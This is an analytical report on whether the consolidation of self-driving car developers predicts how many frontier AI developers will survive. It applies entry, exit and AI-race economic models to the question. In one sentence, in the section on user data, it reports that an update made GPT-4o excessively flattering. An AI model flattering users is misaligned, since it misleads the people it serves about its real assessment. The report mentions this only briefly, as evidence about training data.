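# How exits and partnerships among autonomous-vehicle developers bear on the number of frontier AI developers

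## The question and the two industries compared

Dozens of companies once tested autonomous vehicles in California, and one of them, Waymo, now runs a driverless ride service there at scale. Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019) counted 65 companies with state testing permits in December 2019. In September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, according to regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, had about 100 vehicles that month, compared with Waymo's nearly 4,000, and its San Francisco rides were still free, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

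Companies that train the most capable AI systems also spend very large sums before they earn anything from them, and these costs are rising. The question is whether the history of self-driving cars gives any reason to expect that only a few AI developers will remain, and what that would mean for safety and regulation.

### What each kind of developer does, and why it spends first

An autonomous-vehicle developer builds the system that drives the car, including the sensors, the software that interprets their data and decides what the car does next, and sometimes the chips. Making the car and running the taxi service are separate businesses, though some firms combine them. Zoox designs its own vehicle, without a steering wheel or pedals, while Waymo fits its system to modified conventional cars. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

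Most of a developer's early spending comes before the first fare, and California law sets the order of the steps. A developer tests with a human safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for permission to deploy. Mishra (2026) reported that rules of April 2026 require 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles. A separate regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), controls fares. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company may charge passengers once it enters a deployment programme, which requires the DMV's deployment permit. Companies in the earlier pilot programmes carry passengers for free.

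The required mileage is a small part of the expense. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, on Hubbard's figures, and at that pace they cover 50,000 miles in under four hours. Most of the money goes into making the system good enough for a company to risk removing the driver, and nobody can know beforehand how long that will take. Costs continue after the driver is removed. In the same quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no rider aboard, and remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides. Even Waymo, the leader, has to go back to the regulator to expand. In its filing with the CPUC (2026), it sought approval for a new vehicle, the Ojai, and for an updated passenger safety plan to go with a wider territory.

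A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear examples. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers through a vast amount of computation, so developers spend much of their money on chips, data centres and electricity, and much of the rest on researchers. They also pay engineers to build virtual environments in which a model works on hard problems and learns from its correct answers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) regard training in these environments as the most important way of improving models today.

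Here too the money goes out first, since a model earns nothing until its training ends, and training cannot start until the computers are in place. It is easy to mistake the price of a training run for the price of being able to do one. The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, works out the difference for OpenAI's GPT-4. That run took three months, a sixteenth of the equipment's assumed four-year life, so a run costing $63 million implies a data centre costing about $1 billion. (A check against another company's data centre halves the ratio, so the figure is rough.)

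An AI developer can sell its latest model while it trains the next, whereas a robotaxi firm earns no fares until the regulator lets it charge. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers still lose a great deal of money, but they attribute the losses more to investment in research and growth than to earlier models failing to pay for themselves.

### Exits, partnerships and kinds of cost

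Here, an exit means that a firm stops developing the core technology itself, whether it closes the unit, sells it or switches to a cheaper product. Ford and Volkswagen exited when they shut down Argo AI, the self-driving company they backed. Brooke (2023) reports in *AV Life After Argo AI* that insiders saw friction between the two carmakers as the main cause, which is a reason not to read every exit as proof that the costs were too high.

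A partnership is a contract or minority investment through which firms share money, computing power, vehicles or customers while staying separate. Uber, which had earlier sold its own self-driving unit, now offers driverless rides in Dubai with the Chinese company Baidu, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). Licence-and-hire deals, which are common in AI, fall between an exit and a partnership. In these deals, a large firm hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The start-up still exists legally, but it may have nobody left to train the next model.

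Capital intensity is how much a firm must spend up front for each unit of revenue. A $1 billion training run is a fairly light burden if it leads to $10 billion in sales, but it would bankrupt most companies if it led to only $100 million. Goldstein and Salib rest much of their case on this ratio because people who worry about the cost of AI tend to cite the spending without the sales.

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves, such as the wages Argo AI paid its engineers. Chips are harder to classify. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, gives them a useful life of one to three years and expects that after a crash a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be worth comparatively little. Yet by mid-2026 SpaceX, whose Grok models had fallen behind, was renting spare computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month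 and to Alphabet for $920 million a month, according to *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors. So a firm may recover much of its spending on chips if it gives up during a boom, but probably not during a bust. Firms also choose some of their sunk costs, which economists call endogenous. For example, when each firm spends more to beat the others on quality, that spending grows with the market.

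A shakeout is a period in which the number of firms in a young industry falls sharply while output keeps growing. Something close to this happened in leading-edge chipmaking. According to tmychow, 26 foundries made 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s, and three made 7-nanometre chips in 2020. Many of the firms that stopped making the most advanced chips kept making older kinds, so the size of the fall depends on whether one counts all chipmakers or only those making the newest chips.

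### Why the number of frontier developers has no single answer

The number of AI developers also depends on which ones qualify. Goldstein and Salib count three firms at the very frontier, or three and a half: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe xAI. Including firms about six months behind adds Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which are fast followers, developers that reach the leaders' earlier capability some months later at much lower cost. *The Warring States Period* counts ten labs working at scale. Demirer counts 85 creators of models in December 2025, and the OECD counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026. The later figure is smaller, presumably because the two counts include different models.

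Long and short lists of AI developers can both be accurate descriptions of the same market. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it, even though its own count of developers is rising. Demirer finds that most newcomers specialise in open models, which anyone can download and run, while the number of companies with closed models has stayed fairly level. The short list is more relevant to concerns about what the single most capable system might do, and the long list to concerns about misuse of last year's capabilities.

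The number of self-driving firms depends on the cut-off in much the same way. In autumn 2026 the California DMV (2026) listed 26 firms permitted to test with a driver, six to test without one and four to deploy. One of the four is Mercedes-Benz, whose permission covers only daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles an hour. In August, Road to Autonomy found that only Waymo was charging for driverless rides in the state. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area kept an employee in the driver's seat and operated under the kind of permit limousine companies hold.

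Partnerships and subsidiaries also make frontier AI developers harder to count. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital once counted five "finalists" in the AI race, each with a GPT-4-level model and enough capital to continue. It treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one finalist and Amazon and Anthropic as another. Kshirsagar likewise treats OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate members of coalitions led by the cloud companies. Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that neither Microsoft nor Amazon fully controls its start-up and that Microsoft and OpenAI are in conflict as often as they collaborate. The pairs also became less distinct in February 2026, when Amazon joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI.

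A lab that decides for itself when a model is safe to release is a separate developer for questions about safety. When the question is who can keep paying for development, the lab and its backer may be closer to a single unit, because losing the backer could force the lab to close.

The count also depends on whether it includes Chinese labs. *The Warring States Period* lists ten labs, of which five are American, four are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) and one, Mistral, is French. Even this longer list omits Qwen, which Goldstein and Salib include among the followers. An American legislator deciding which companies a domestic law would cover might start with the five American labs, while a strategist asking who could overtake the leaders would start with at least ten. Waymo's dominance in cars is likewise specific to California, and Baidu's cars carry paying passengers in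 Dubai.

Any of these numbers can go out of date quickly. Within a year of naming its five finalists, Sequoia Capital was describing a new cohort that included Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and DeepSeek. *The Warring States Period* opens with new models from SpaceX and Meta upsetting, within a few weeks, what had looked like a two-way contest between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three questions for the evidence

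The number of frontier developers that will survive as costs rise depends on how fast revenue grows relative to up-front costs, how long investors and parent companies will cover losses, and whether fast followers can earn enough to stay in business a few months behind the leaders.

Having fewer developers might make AI safer by reducing racing, in which developers speed up or cut precautions because a rival might get there first. But two companies can race as hard as ten, and rivalry can also raise safety effort if customers and governments favour the developer they trust most. The effect of rivalry on safety effort, in either direction, is called safety competition. Whether rivalry raises or lowers safety effort overall is an open question.

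Fewer developers may be easier to regulate, since a regulator can inspect three companies more closely than forty. Some AI rules already target a small group through a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. But a few rich companies may have more influence over the rules. Road to Autonomy reports that Waymo doubled its federal lobbying spending to over $1 million in the second quarter of 2026. Regulation can also be part of why so few firms remain. Road to Autonomy attributes much of Waymo's growing advantage in California to permits that its competitors still lack.

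### Who has compared AI with earlier costly industries

To work out how many AI labs an investor should back, tmychow mainly compares them to chipmakers. The cost of a chip plant used to double about every four years, and as it rose, fewer firms could afford to keep making the most advanced chips. In the same post, tmychow rejects trading firms as a model for AI. Several of them prosper side by side because each guards its own secrets, but tmychow argues that secrets leak in California, where employers cannot enforce non-compete clauses, and that more computing power improves an AI model at almost everything. If capability keeps rising with computation, tmychow expects investors to lose their money on most frontier labs.

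*The Warring States Period* partly retreats from a similar position. Its writer believed in 2025 that the need for capital would concentrate returns in OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of established companies. By mid-2026 the writer still thought that capital decides who can compete, but admitted underestimating how willing investors around the world were to finance challengers.

Lawyers on both sides of a debate about whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, use railways as an example. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of one, since a model is expensive to train and cheap to run, and they want the government to act early. Goldstein and Salib reply that if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, as they say the cost of training has, a second company could have built the same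 line two years later for an eighth of the price and competed on fares. They also cite airlines and power plants as industries that looked like natural monopolies but turned out not to be. They want to prevent price controls and similar measures.

Kshirsagar uses railways, electricity and telecoms to ask who keeps the gains after a crash. In all three, investors lost money and ownership became concentrated; by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railway mileage. But the track, power stations and fibre lasted for decades and continued to benefit farmers, factories and internet companies. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave benefits that last as long, because chips age quickly and the cloud companies can compete with the businesses that build on their models. The number of developers that survive is secondary to this argument.

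Self-driving cars have received much less attention as a parallel to AI labs. Brooke treats the closure of Argo AI as part of a consolidation that every new industry goes through, but does not make that comparison. Nobody appears to have made it in full, so this report draws on separate records of the two industries.

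## Economic models of how many firms a costly race can support

A market can support only a limited number of firms when each must pay a large sum before it sells anything. Economists often estimate that number with a model of competition that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells everyone's output. Under free entry, new firms keep entering until the next one would lose money.

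### The free-entry formula

*Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, gives the derivation in a few lines. The price is 1 − X/S, where S is the size of the market and X is total output, so buyers would take S units if the product were free and none at a price of 1. If an extra unit costs nothing to make, a firm that makes x units earns x(1 − X/S).

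Making one more unit adds its price, 1 − X/S, to that sum and subtracts 1/S for each of the firm's other x units, because the added output lowers the price. The firm stops expanding when the two effects cancel out, which happens when 1 − X/S − x/S = 0. With N identical firms, X equals Nx, so each firm makes S/(N + 1) units and the price is 1/(N + 1). Each firm therefore earns price times output, or S/(N + 1)². N + 1 is squared because a new entrant both takes some of the other firms' sales and lowers the price.

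If entering costs F, all N firms can cover it only when S/(N + 1)² is at least F. The largest number of firms the market can support is therefore √(S/F) − 1, rounded down. With S = 100, that is nine firms when F = 1, four when F = 4 and one when F = 25.

| Fixed cost F | √(S/F) − 1 | Firms | Each firm earns | Each would earn with one more firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.78 |
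| 10 | 2.16 | 2 | 11.11 | 6.25 |

A firm alone in this market earns 25, so a fixed cost above 25 leaves no firms at all.

The number of firms depends only on the ratio of S to F. If the cost rises from 1 to 10 while the market grows from 100 to 1,000, there is still room for nine firms. The number of firms also grows more slowly than the market. With F fixed at 1, the market has to quadruple, from 100 to 400, to raise the count from nine to 19. A rising cost of entry therefore reduces the number of firms only if the cost grows faster than the market.

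The number of firms a market can support also depends on how hard they compete on price, and Cournot's assumption is a middle case. In Bertrand competition, firms selling identical products undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of serving one more customer. No firm with a rival recovers any of its fixed cost, so only one can last. If the firms instead act as a cartel and share the 25 that a monopolist would earn, the market can support 25 firms at a fixed cost of 1 each, or six at a fixed cost of 4. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) analyses all three kinds of competition. Because fiercer price competition supports fewer firms in the long run, a price war among AI developers is weak evidence that many of them will survive.

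Mankiw and Whinston found that free entry brings too many firms into the Cournot market. Where three firms would give the largest total benefit to buyers and sellers, seven enter, and where eight would be best, 26 enter. This happens because an entrant profits from the sales it takes from rivals, but that transfer does not benefit society, and each entrant adds another fixed cost. Free entry can instead bring in too few firms when products differ, because buyers value variety and an entrant cannot charge for all of that value. The calculation includes only buyers' benefits and firms' costs, so it does not show whether fewer AI developers would be safer.

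### When firms choose how much to spend

The formula treats F as given, like the price of a piece of equipment, but a frontier AI developer takes its rivals into account when choosing how much to spend on its next model. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) develops a theory of such endogenous sunk costs, mainly advertising and research.

Improving a product costs the same whether a million people buy it or 100 million, but an improvement that lets a firm charge each buyer $1 more is worth $1 million in the small market and $100 million in the large one. As the market grows, every firm therefore has reason to spend more on quality, and a firm that doesn't loses customers to its rivals. Much of the extra revenue goes into a higher F, so the number of firms stops rising, and concentration does not fall below a certain floor however large the market becomes.

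A simple version of the model shows the size of the market dropping out. Suppose that buyers together spend a fixed amount S and choose whatever offers the most quality per dollar, and that firms choose their quality and then compete as Cournot described. Each of N equal firms then earns S/N² before its fixed cost. If one firm raises its quality by 1% while the others stand still, its earnings rise by about 2(N − 1)²/N percent. Suppose that the improvement raises its fixed cost by g percent. Free entry makes earnings equal to the fixed cost, so the firm stops improving its product when the two percentages are equal:

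2(N − 1)²/N = g

The number of firms the market can support does not depend on market size in this equation. It is three if a 1% improvement in quality costs 2.7% more, and six if it costs 10% more. The market has room for more firms when quality is more expensive to improve, because each firm gains less from outspending the rest.

Sutton checked the theory against 20 food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) tested it on different data and confirmed most of the predictions. Minimum concentration was higher where firms competed through advertising or research, and it fell more slowly there as the market grew. The theory predicts only this minimum, and real markets can be far more concentrated, which is why Sutton's later review, *Market Structure* (2007), calls the method the "bounds approach". Its evidence comes from established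 industries and does not show how quickly a young industry would approach the minimum.

### Why many firms enter and most leave

Young industries often attract many more firms than can last. Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, explains the shakeouts that follow by the advantage that size gives in research. A process improvement that saves one cent per unit is worth $1 million a year to a firm that sells 100 million units a year and $10,000 to a firm that sells one million. The larger firm therefore spends more on improving its process, its costs fall faster, and it grows further. As the price drops, new firms stop entering and the smaller firms leave, even while total output is still rising.

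A single invention can have a similar effect. Jovanovic and MacDonald's *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* studied American tyre makers, many of which went out of business in the 1920s. The exits seemed to stem from the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916 that some firms failed to adopt. Car sales did not appear to explain the timing.

Klepper's mechanism fits AI closely, because reducing the computation needed for each answer is worth most to the developer whose models answer the most questions. It also fits robotaxis, because a software improvement that cuts calls to remote staff is worth more to an operator with 4,000 vehicles than to one with 100.

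### Who quits first

When too many firms are in a market, each would rather another left. Economists call this a war of attrition. Every firm loses money while its rival stays, and the one that outlasts the other collects the profits. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, proved that the larger firm gives up first in a declining industry where large and small firms have the same cost per unit.

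For example, suppose the price equals D minus total output, and D falls steadily as buyers lose interest. A large firm's plant makes three units and a small firm's plant makes one. Each unit costs 1 to make, and neither plant can run at part capacity. Together they make four units, so both firms lose money once D falls below 5. Alone, the large firm could break even until D reached 4, and the small firm until D reached 2.

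Once D falls below 4, the large firm is certain to leave. Just before then, the small firm will accept some losses because it will soon have the market to itself. The large firm foresees this, so it has no reason to stay then either. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment back to D = 5, so the large firm leaves as soon as the losses begin.

The result depends on falling demand, equal unit costs, plants that are either open or shut, and firms that know each other's position. If larger firms have much lower unit costs, the small firm leaves first, although Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggested that the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly large. In their paper *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (1990), firms can reduce capacity gradually, and the large firms shrink first until they are the same size as their smaller rivals.

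*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) drops the assumption that firms know each other's costs. Each knows only its own, and the longer its rival stays, the more likely it seems that the rival's costs are low. A firm with high costs therefore gives up sooner, so cost rather than size determines the order of exit.

The evidence on how size affects exit is mixed. Lieberman's *Exit from Declining Industries* used data on 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small, and that small plants closed more often. Among plants of the same size, though, those belonging to large firms with several plants were more likely to close. The evidence that firms wait for rivals to quit is clearer. Takahashi's *Estimating a War of Attrition* (2015) studied American cinemas in the 1950s, when audiences were shrinking, and estimated that this waiting delayed closures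 by 2.7 years on average.

The proof that the larger firm leaves first assumes shrinking demand, so it does not carry over directly to AI, where demand is growing. A larger developer also has an advantage because it can spread training costs over more customers. A slump could make the proof more applicable, especially to a developer tied to data centres that it could neither fill nor rent out. Firms can remain for years in a market that will not support them all, so the number of developers today may be well above the number that will last. Self-driving firms were in a similar position before they earned any fares, when their parent companies or investors paid to keep them in the market.

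### The case that AI tends towards monopoly

The economist Anton Korinek and the AI policy researcher Jai Vipra have twice applied this kind of reasoning to foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among the models behind them. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead.

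They argued that AI development has economies of scale because the cost of training is fixed, so the average cost per answer falls as a developer serves more people. It also has economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, and the developer pays for most of the training once. Newcomers also have to compete for scarce chips, data and researchers. They noted that a single producer would be cheapest, since several developers training similar models duplicate the cost, but that it would also hold great market power.

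The market had changed by the time Korinek and Vipra published their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They reported that 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and competition looked close to Bertrand competition, which supports the fewest firms in the free-entry model.

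Korinek and Vipra no longer treat concentration as the likely outcome, but they describe two ways it could happen. One is tipping, in which a contested market swings to one or a few firms. In many online platform markets, firms entered and lost heavily for years before a shakeout left a few survivors earning monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra list four causes: economies of scale and scope, network effects (a service becoming more valuable as more people use it), feedback from user data, and customers' reluctance to switch. They consider network effects much weaker for AI models, since one person gains little directly when another joins ChatGPT, and they do not think user data is the main source of better models. Economies of scale are as strong for AI models as for platforms, and costs are rising far more quickly.

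Korinek and Vipra note that a market of a given size supports fewer developers as the cost of a leading model rises, but that more capable models also enlarge the market. They think it unclear which will grow faster, and the free-entry formula depends on the ratio of the two. If the cost triples every year, roughly the past trend in training spending that they cite, while the market doubles, a market with room for nine firms would have room for seven after a year, five after two years and two after five. If the market tripled as well, it would still have room for all nine. They point out that costs cannot outgrow the whole economy forever, so cost growth must slow at some point.

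They add a feedback loop that platforms lacked. A lab with better models can use them to speed up its own research, and so build a still better model sooner than its rivals. When they were writing, Google had just announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code; AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. The loop would help the leader pull away only if further progress did not become too hard too quickly, and if the loop helped the leader more than its rivals. A rival with nearly as good a model gets nearly as much help.

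The other route to concentration is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and puts those models into Gmail. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, which gave it leverage over OpenAI. Such a company could deny rivals the computing power or customers they need. Korinek and Vipra also acknowledge benefits, such as lower prices when one company adds a single markup instead of several companies each adding their own. In the formula, an integrated company can raise F for its rivals or shrink the part of S that they can reach.

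### The reply that AI is not a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib direct their essay at Narechania and Sitaraman, but it also applies to Korinek and Vipra's arguments. They argue that high fixed costs and low running costs are not enough to create a natural monopoly. If one factory could meet world demand for ping-pong balls, a second would be wasteful. But once the first factory was running at full capacity, a second company might add capacity as cheaply as the first company could.

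Much of their case rests on the ratio of up-front cost to revenue, for which they give rough figures for OpenAI. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while serving users cost around $5 billion and expected revenue for 2025 was over $13 billion. On those numbers, training costs are small relative to revenue. But the up-front cost F that a frontier developer has to cover also includes research, failed experiments and the next model. A lab's current losses would be a choice if it could stop this investment and keep its customers, but on Sutton's account it can't, because it would soon be selling an inferior product.

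The essay rests on three structural features of the industry, of which fast following matters most for the number of developers. Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek's V3, a model released in late 2024 that far outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now repeat the result without paying for that research.

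They expect fast following to continue, partly because the cost of training a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. Doubling a model's performance also takes several orders of magnitude more computation, so a developer that spends a tenth as much gets a model that is only somewhat worse.

The essay cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of the largest training runs has meanwhile been doubling about every eight months. A follower that matches the leader's model eight months later thus pays half of what the leader paid, and a quarter of what the leader is by then spending on a new one. With a lag of a year, the follower pays an eighth of the leader's current cost. Many firms can offer last year's capabilities, though fewer can afford to stay six months behind. Following is always cheaper than leading, but at any fixed lag the follower's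 cost also doubles every eight months.

Fast following also reduces what leaders can earn. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge high prices only for tasks that no freely available model can yet do, and only until a follower catches up. This is a strong argument against lasting monopoly profits, but a weaker one for a large number of frontier developers, because those temporary profits pay for the next model.

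The second feature concerns data. Models now learn through reinforcement learning on problems supplied by engineers, not users, so a lab with more users has no great advantage. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again if models had to learn physical work, such as an electrician's, by directing people on the job. Korinek and Vipra had already given user data a minor role, so the two sides are close on this point. The argument leaves out the feedback loop in which a lab's models speed up its own research.

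The third is that some market power may be useful. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea that innovation is highest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from success. About four firms at the frontier, with followers soon copying them, might be close to that balance. Goldstein and Salib therefore oppose price controls and would do nothing about market power for now. Their argument is about whether concentration is harmful, so it would hold even if Korinek and Vipra were right about where the market is heading.

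Goldstein and Salib also point out that AI models are not interchangeable. Some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics, so customers may keep paying for several. These differences move the market away from Bertrand competition and leave room for more firms.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful number would be the ratio of a lab's yearly profit from its newest models, after running costs, to everything it spends to stay at the frontier. If profit keeps pace with spending, the free-entry formula gives a stable number of developers, as Goldstein and Salib expect. If spending grows faster, the number falls, even if total AI revenue is growing quickly. Goldstein and Salib illustrate a competitive future with four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in revenue and a 1% profit margin,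 or $100 billion in profit a year. Korinek and Vipra, extending past trends, thought that a single model could cost $1 trillion by the end of this decade. If prices covered little more than the cost of running the models, as Goldstein and Salib suppose, none of the four companies could pay for such a model from a year's profit.

Another unknown, which affects Sutton's g, is how much more customers will pay for the best model than for one that is six months old. If buyers paid for performance itself, and doubling it took a thousand times the computation, g would be about 10 and the simple model above would leave room for six firms. But a small gain on a test can separate a model that finishes a job unsupervised from one that needs constant checking. If customers pay far more for the first, extra spending raises the quality they value quite easily, so g is low and the floor on concentration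 is high. If most customers are content with the older model, there would be plenty of business for followers but less revenue to support the leaders.

If followers stayed six months behind the leaders while AI did more and more of the research, that would suggest that the research loop helps everyone about equally. A steadily widening gap would support Korinek and Vipra's concern about a leader pulling away, although export controls or a chip shortage could also widen it.

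Self-driving cars differ from AI models on the point that matters most to Goldstein and Salib, which is whether a follower can sell a slightly worse product. An AI follower can sell a cheaper, slightly worse model to people who do not need the best, but a robotaxi firm whose system is slightly too unreliable to run without a driver cannot sell driverless rides and has to find another product, such as driver assistance. The market for followers is therefore much smaller in self-driving, and one would expect more exits among self-driving firms than among AI developers even if the two races cost the same.

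## Models of how the number of racers affects safety

The models of entry and exit leave out accidents. A separate group of models focuses on them. In this group, several developers race to build a powerful technology, and a developer that takes fewer precautions moves faster. Most of these models take the number of racers as given and predict how careful each one will be.

### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI, and much later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

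A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ means that capability matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which will rarely change the winner if μ is 10 but often will if μ is 0.5.

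Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a disaster that is more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

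s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is larger than 1

With μ = 2 and e = 1, teams take every precaution in a two-team race, choose s = 0.67 in a three-team race and choose s = 0.4 in a five-team race. The chance of disaster is therefore zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five.

Because n and e appear only as a product, halving enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams. Five teams with e = 0.5 choose s = 0.8 and are safer than three teams with e = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this idea to a promise by AI firms to share extremely large profits. A firm that would receive part of the winner's profits minds losing less, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

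### When teams know where they stand

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk, since they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ in capability between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake.

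With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams do not know whether they are ahead, because a team that knows a rival is close behind can tell when a small cut in precautions would decide the race.

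Extra teams do not always add risk. In the first column, adding teams does not change the risk as long as ne is no greater than μ, because every team is already taking full precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can reduce risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster rises from 19% with two teams to 44% with five, but with μ = 4 it falls from 4.7% to 4.0%. When μ = 4, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

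The figures in the third column are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Two teams with capabilities of 2.0 and 1.9 have a gap of 0.1, so the leader sets its safety at 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Five teams spread evenly from 0 to 2 have a gap of 0.5 between the top two, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Average risk rises with the number of teams only because a larger random group is more likely to contain two strong teams close together.

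The effect of exits on safety depends on which firms leave, and firms do not leave at random. Suppose five firms have capabilities of 2.0, 1.9, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. If the three weakest quit, the leader's safety stays at 0.1. If only the runner-up quits, the gap widens to 1.0 and the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and in this example the merger that would improve safety is one between the top two.

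The finding that information is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck can also decide the winner. A decisiveness parameter, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and 99% if m = 10.

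Public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. Otherwise, the chance that two states learn they are far apart and compete less outweighs the danger that they learn they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had progressed. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

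A wide gap between leader and laggard can also be unsafe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Who can cause a disaster, and who pays for it

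In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, mainly assume that every developer can cause one independently. Total risk then rises with the number of developers, even if none of them changes its behaviour. If each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 41% with five.

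The first assumption fits a race in which the first powerful system determines the outcome. The second fits accidents that any lab could have while training or testing a model, where the departure of a weak but careless lab does reduce the risk.

In models by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race over many rounds, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The models are evolutionary, so developers come to adopt whichever strategies have worked best instead of calculating an ideal choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes developers that always follow precautions and developers that never do.

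Even when the firm taking a risk bears all the harm, more rivals can strengthen its incentive to take that risk. Suppose that tied winners share the prize, and ignore the smaller amounts that firms earn along the way. If all N firms comply with the rules, each expects 1/N of the prize. A firm that never complies finishes first and keeps the whole prize unless it suffers a disaster, which happens with probability p. A firm therefore gains by breaking the rules if p is below 1 − 1/N, which is 50% with two firms and 80% with five.

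Among developers, a robotaxi crash mostly harms the one whose car was involved, so Han's assumption fits self-driving better. Losing control of a highly capable AI system would harm everyone, including careful developers.

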